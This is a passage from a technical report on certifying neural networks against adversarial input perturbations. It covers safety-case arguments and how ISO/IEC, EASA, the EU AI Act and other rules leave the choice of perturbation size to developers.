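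Unlike an ordinary robustness certificate, this one can hold even if an attacker can change the car's action. If the attacker can make the car brake instead of keeping its speed, and both actions are safe, the certificate still holds. Requiring every prediction to stay the same would therefore be stricter than necessary for safety.

With five possible actions, the tree could contain about 30 billion sequences of 15 decisions, but a small ε usually lets the attacker cause only a few of them. Wu and colleagues rarely reached their limit of 500 situations per certificate. They certified simulated highway driving over 5, 10 and 15 decisions. Neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training gave meaningful certificates, but a method that also trained the position estimates to withstand perturbations did well in all three driving scenarios.

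The guarantee holds only if the simulator predicts the result of each action exactly. It also covers nothing after the last decision. The car might get through the fifteenth decision without a collision, but an attacker might have put it on a course where it can no longer avoid one. Ruling that out would require a proof that the car can still stop safely from every final state. Each certificate also starts from one known traffic situation, so a claim about a year of driving still needs an operational profile of starting situations.

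### A robustness claim inside a safety argument

A safety argument, or safety case, is a structured justification that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment. Dong and colleagues arrange it as a tree, with the claim that the system is acceptably safe at the top. They replace this vague claim with a list of safety requirements, which requires a separate argument that the list is complete. They then divide the requirements among the system's components until each claim is specific enough for tests or proofs to support it.

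They work through part of this for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. In a hazard study, a team considers what would happen if a value in each data flow were late, wrong or missing. If the object detector sends a wrong label to the path planner, the vehicle may steer erratically, come too close to a structure or hit it. A fault tree then shows which combinations of component failures lead to each hazard, so engineers can work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to a limit for each component.

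With invented numbers, suppose the classifier makes four errors an hour, 1% of them happen close to a structure, and the sonar misses the structure one time in 1,000. The vehicle then hits something

4 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00004 times an hour,

or once in 25,000 hours. If the operator tolerates only one collision in 100,000 hours, the classifier has to improve to one error an hour, or the sonar has to become four times as reliable. A limit on λ derived in this way has a reason behind it, which a robust accuracy chosen in advance does not.

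The multiplication is valid only if the sonar fails independently of the camera. If whatever confuses the camera also makes the sonar miss one structure in ten, the vehicle hits something every 250 hours. An attacker undermines the calculation further by causing the error just when the vehicle is close to a structure, which leaves only the sonar as protection. The argument therefore needs a separate branch for attacks. Average failure rates don't help there, so the evidence has to come from certificates, limits on who can reach the input, and safeguards that work even when the classifier is wrong.

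A certificate supports one narrow claim in that branch, such as that no change of up to 2/255 in any colour value can alter the label of a given image. To get from there to a safe vehicle, the argument needs several more claims, each with its own check during operation:

| Claim | How it can turn out false | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the image stay within ε | Dirt, glare or a sticker | Compare the image with a second camera |
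| The label was correct to begin with | An unfamiliar object | Compare the label with sonar or a map |
| The test images represent actual use | A new site, season or camera | Track the operational profile |
| The installed model is the certified one | An update, or a base network without its smoothing | Verify the model's version at start-up |
| The vehicle can cope with a wrong label | The planner acts on a single bad frame | Keep the greatest safe distance when uncertain |

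Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile continuously from live data and using a detector for sudden changes. They also suggest recalculating the class separation as new labelled examples arrive, and updating the safety argument whenever these estimates change. Their hazard study adds acoustic guidance as a backup for the camera.

The inputs a system receives in use can differ from its test inputs in ways that people hardly notice. Ford and colleagues found that an ImageNet network was 57% accurate on images with strong random noise, but only 10% accurate on the published versions of those images, which had been compressed as JPEGs. A person can hardly tell the two versions apart. A software update that changes how a vehicle compresses camera images could therefore invalidate the vehicle's earlier test results.

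Monitors of the operational profile react slowly because they need many inputs to distinguish a real change from chance variation. They can warn an operator that a vehicle has moved into murkier water, but a two-second attack ends before they can detect it. Against attacks, the safety argument has to rely on checks that work within a frame or two, such as the sonar, and an attacker who knows about those checks may try to fool them too.

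Dong and colleagues leave much of their argument unfinished. It covers whether the vehicle labels objects correctly, but not whether it locates them accurately, detects them in time or tracks them from frame to frame. They propose setting the overall safety target by comparison with human divers and remote operators, but found that hardly anyone has collected data on how often those people have accidents.

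## What do standards and regulators require?

The main standards and laws on robustness require developers to consider changes to a model's input but largely let them choose the size of those changes. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act names adversarial examples but sets no limit on the size of the perturbation. A draft international standard requires developers to set limits before a test and justify them, but these limits apply to the failure rate, not to ε.

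These texts also differ in how binding they are. The AI Act is law, but an international standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes it compulsory. A regulator's guidance describes the evidence an applicant will probably need for approval.

### The international standards on neural networks

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a series called ISO/IEC 24029, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 1 (2021) is an overview and sets no requirements. It defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". No system can do that, so testers need narrower goals, which Part 1 leaves each organisation to set.

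Part 1 lists the "maximum stable space for perturbation resistance" as one goal for mathematical proofs. If that space is a ball around an input, its radius is the robustness radius. Part 1 names three ways to prove such a property: solvers, optimisation, and abstract interpretation, which includes interval bounds.

Part 1 also gives an example of a badly defined goal: a network must cope with inputs unlike its training data. Its improved version adds that the inputs come from the same domain and that testers use listed metrics. The improved version still sets no perturbation size or pass mark, so two testers could apply it to the same network and reach opposite verdicts.

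Another weakness is that the recommended workflow allows a developer to change the test until the network passes. Testers state their goals, plan and run the tests, analyse the results and decide whether the network has met the goals. If it hasn't, they return to an earlier step, where they may add goals or modify the metrics. This is sensible if the test was badly designed.

ISO/IEC's Part 2 (2023) contains requirements and covers formal methods, which include the verifiers that prove robustness. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. Developers can ask a closed question about stability, such as whether a variation stays under a threshold, or the open question "what is the largest stable domain?" Running a verifier at a chosen ε answers a closed question, while finding the robustness radius answers the open one, at least when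 the domain is a ball.

Under Part 2, a stability criterion must state the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property that should hold. A developer could meet this requirement with "every image within 2/255 of this one under L∞ gets the same label". The stability clauses give no way to decide whether 2/255 is enough.

Part 2 recommends bounding the attributes that describe the inputs, but this hardly restricts ε, because Part 2 defines a bounded domain as a set with a finite number of objects. The set of all 8-bit colour images of 32 by 32 pixels is finite, with 256^3,072 members, so even a ball containing all of them is bounded in this sense.

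The rule for comparing networks is more useful. It requires that the networks perform the same task and that the developer assess them with the same criterion, objective and domain. A supplier who certifies predictions at 2/255 therefore can't use that result to claim an advantage over a competitor who certifies at 8/255. Part 2 also states that a proof about one test image does not extend to other images.

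### Thresholds in the draft of Part 3

ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025) covers statistical methods. ISO circulated it for comment in December 2025, so the wording may change. The draft treats adversarial robustness as part of "in-domain" robustness, which concerns unusual conditions that can occur within a system's intended use.

Developers have to set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the use case and existing good practice, and justify it in their documentation. The draft describes three kinds:

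- the largest acceptable drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions
- the largest acceptable share of failed test cases
- the largest acceptable probability that the network violates a robustness property.

All three limit how often the network may fail without constraining the size of the perturbations in the test, even though the failure rate depends heavily on that size. A developer could set a strict failure limit of 1% and then meet it by testing only tiny perturbations.

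The draft is less strict about perturbation size. It requires developers to define thresholds but only recommends a formal description of the perturbations' type, variability and intensity, with a justification (ISO documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations). Developers must also document the criteria for the unusual conditions they consider, but these criteria need not include a size.

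Another gap is that the draft lets a developer set the threshold after the project has started. The developer must then set it during design and development, based on "a baseline performance evaluation", and may already know how the network performs. A weak baseline could justify a lenient threshold, much as Gerlach and colleagues' method gives a more fragile model a smaller ε.

A limit on the performance drop needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy, or a classifier that gives every input the same label could pass.

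The two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness suggests computing the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation", which is ε, but gives no value, no norm and no rule for choosing either. It lists FGSM and PGD among the possible methods but sets no minimum attack strength, so the choice of attack could decide the result. If the maximum misclassification rate were 50%, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues would pass a test using a one-step attack and fail one using a twenty-step attack at the same ε.

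Elsewhere, the draft describes a method that takes the same approach as the CLEVER score, and advises using such methods only to compare models, not as an absolute assessment. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov found many false CLEVER scores, which supports this advice.

The draft also requires tests on meaningful combinations of perturbations, such as poor light with sensor noise. Once the system is in use, the operator must collect representative data and check the network against the original thresholds, at intervals that depend on the risk. These checks could reveal a dirty lens or a new environment, but they would probably miss an attack that affects only a few inputs.

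### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA wrote its objectives in anticipation of future rules and describes them as neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

Three of the objectives concern different kinds of perturbation:

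| Objective | What varies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11, stability of the learning algorithm | The training | Replaced data points, wrong labels, random starting values |
| LM-12, stability of the trained model | The input in operation | Sensor noise |
| LM-13, robustness in adverse conditions | The input in operation | Snow, fog, unfamiliar inputs, "adversarial" test cases |

EASA's objective LM-12 is the closest to ε-robustness. The applicant should verify that the model remains stable under "anticipated perturbations" throughout its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. LM-12 doesn't specify the size of these perturbations, so the applicant has to determine what size to anticipate and convince EASA that it is right.

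The "adversarial" cases in LM-13 are broader than adversarial perturbations. EASA defines them as cases that are not based on the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour, and it sets no limit on their size and no pass mark. It suggests using optimisation tools to search for harmful inputs as an attacker would, then adding those inputs to the training data. This retraining can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the applicant would have to repeat the other tests.

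EASA considers formal methods promising for LM-13 but acknowledges that they appear limited to local evaluations. Stability must hold throughout the operational design domain, but a certificate covers only a ball around one input, so applicants must rely mainly on test cases for the rest of the domain.

The applicant should repeat the stability and robustness checks after converting the model to run on the aircraft's hardware. The suggested tests for the converted model still include bad weather and unfamiliar inputs, but no longer adversarial cases. Under another objective, the applicant should verify that the conversion has not harmed the model's defined properties. This partly fills the gap, because if robustness at a stated ε is one of those properties, the applicant has to check it again.

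Two projects by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, helped to prepare this guidance. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report on the second project, calls it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move from the development computer to the aircraft. The report is expressly not binding advice and creates no expectations about future certification.

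Readers should check how each of these documents defines ε and δ. In the usual mathematical definition of a continuous function, δ limits the change in the input and ε limits the change in the output. In robustness research, ε limits the input change and δ is the perturbation itself. Cima and colleagues use δ for noise in the recorded output. The statement "ε = 0.01" could therefore mean that a test allowed only tiny input changes, or that a network's output changed very little. An engineer who copies the number without its definition could report a weak result as a strong one.

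EASA has since started to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the part of the AI Act containing Article 15. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as a generic framework, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply it to individual areas of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA classifies systems by their level of authority and adjusts the assurance requirements to each system's effect on safety. A more critical system therefore needs more evidence, but the classification doesn't determine how large a perturbation the system must withstand.

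In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which adds systems that can operate with no person present. Those systems cannot rely on a pilot to notice a wrong output. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they verified a model's robustness and how they will detect cyber threats after deployment. These questions leave the choice of ε to the applicant but let the authority challenge it.

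### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. It treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which backup systems can help achieve. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples and requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

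A provider can therefore address adversarial examples without increasing the robustness radius. For a hospital that stores scans on a protected server, controlling who can alter the files may be appropriate. The manufacturer of a roadside camera can't control who puts a sticker on a sign, so it has a stronger reason to make the model itself robust. Under the law, the provider initially decides which measures are appropriate.

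In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the Act underspecifies both robustness and how to assess it, so providers have little concrete guidance on how to show compliance. They attribute this to the Act's horizontal approach, which applies the same general obligations to all kinds of AI system. Such obligations could hardly specify a limit in pixel values, because they cover recruitment software as well as medical scanners.

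Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a provider that follows it can presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, covers measures against adversarial examples in almost the same words as Article 15. ISO and IEC prepared Part 2 of their robustness series with the European committee responsible for AI standards, so its definitions may also influence those in the European standards.

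Article 15 also directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the legal provisions with machine-learning research to inform this work. A benchmark needs a fixed ε to produce comparable results, so a common value could become influential even if the law never mentions one. If the benchmark's designers took 8/255 from earlier papers, a research convention would become a safety requirement without any hazard analysis.

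An amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

### Cars and medical devices

Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes rules under the existing laws for cars and aircraft. EASA's proposal is meant to do this for aircraft.

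Car makers also have ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. A network that misreads a sign because of glare usually has no broken part, so the hazard falls under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the work from setting safety requirements for the AI system to gathering evidence for an assurance argument. This work is the right place to derive a required ε, because the developer has to explain which input changes could make the car dangerous.

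The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices with AI lists model evasion, in which an attacker alters inputs to cause wrong predictions, among the cybersecurity threats to these devices. Like Article 15, the guidance treats the attack as a security matter. ISO and IEC count resistance to it as part of robustness, and EASA groups adversarial test cases with those for snow and fog. Because of these differences, a manufacturer that sells in several sectors could easily assign the same test to two departments or fail to assign it at all.

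### Should the developer or the sector set epsilon?

The texts differ in how much they require developers to explain, but in each of them the developer chooses the size:

| Text | Status | Who chooses the size of the perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, Part 2 | Standard, 2023 | Whoever writes the stability criterion |
| ISO/IEC, draft of Part 3 | Draft, December 2025 | The developer, preferably with a justification |
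| EASA, Concept Paper Issue 2 | Guidance, March 2024 | The applicant, subject to EASA's review |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with postponed duties | The provider, unless a harmonised standard sets a size |

The best reason to let developers choose ε is that the same value means different things in different systems. Suppose two cameras store brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. One reaches its maximum at 1,000 units of light and the other at 10,000. A reflection that adds 40 units changes the first camera's values by 0.04, or about 10/255, and the second camera's by 0.004, or about 1/255. A sector-wide limit of 8/255 would cover the reflection for the second camera but not for the first.

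If a common limit were too large for some systems, it would also lower their accuracy on ordinary inputs or require them to ignore changes that matter. Attackers could choose perturbations slightly larger than the published limit, at which a network trained to that limit may fail abruptly, as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did.

A developer who chooses ε has an incentive to choose a value that the product can already withstand. A buyer may not notice, because one supplier's 90% robust accuracy at 2/255 looks better than another's 75% at 8/255, though the second product may be much more robust. Small companies may also lack the data to work out what attackers or bad weather can do. The threat is often the same for the whole sector, because every car that passes a stop sign encounters the same sticker on it.

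Regulators could avoid much of this conflict by specifying the physical change a system must withstand instead of ε. A rule for cars might require them to recognise a stop sign with a sticker up to 10 centimetres wide anywhere on it. At 20 metres, such a sticker might be 10 pixels wide in one car's camera and 5 pixels wide in another's with half the resolution. A certificate against 5-by-5-pixel patches would be enough for the second car at that distance but not for the first. Each manufacturer would convert the sticker's width to pixels for its own camera, and the regulator could check the arithmetic before the tests began.

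The rule would also have to specify how hard testers must search for a harmful pattern, or manufacturers could pass by using a weak attack. Someone would still have to justify the 10 centimetres, but the sector would need to do so only once, and people who know nothing about mathematical norms could take part. The election-security experts in the study by Kamal and colleagues did something similar when they judged noise on printed ballots. An election authority could set one limit on printed noise for all ballot scanners, and each manufacturer could then measure how large that noise becomes in its own scanned images.
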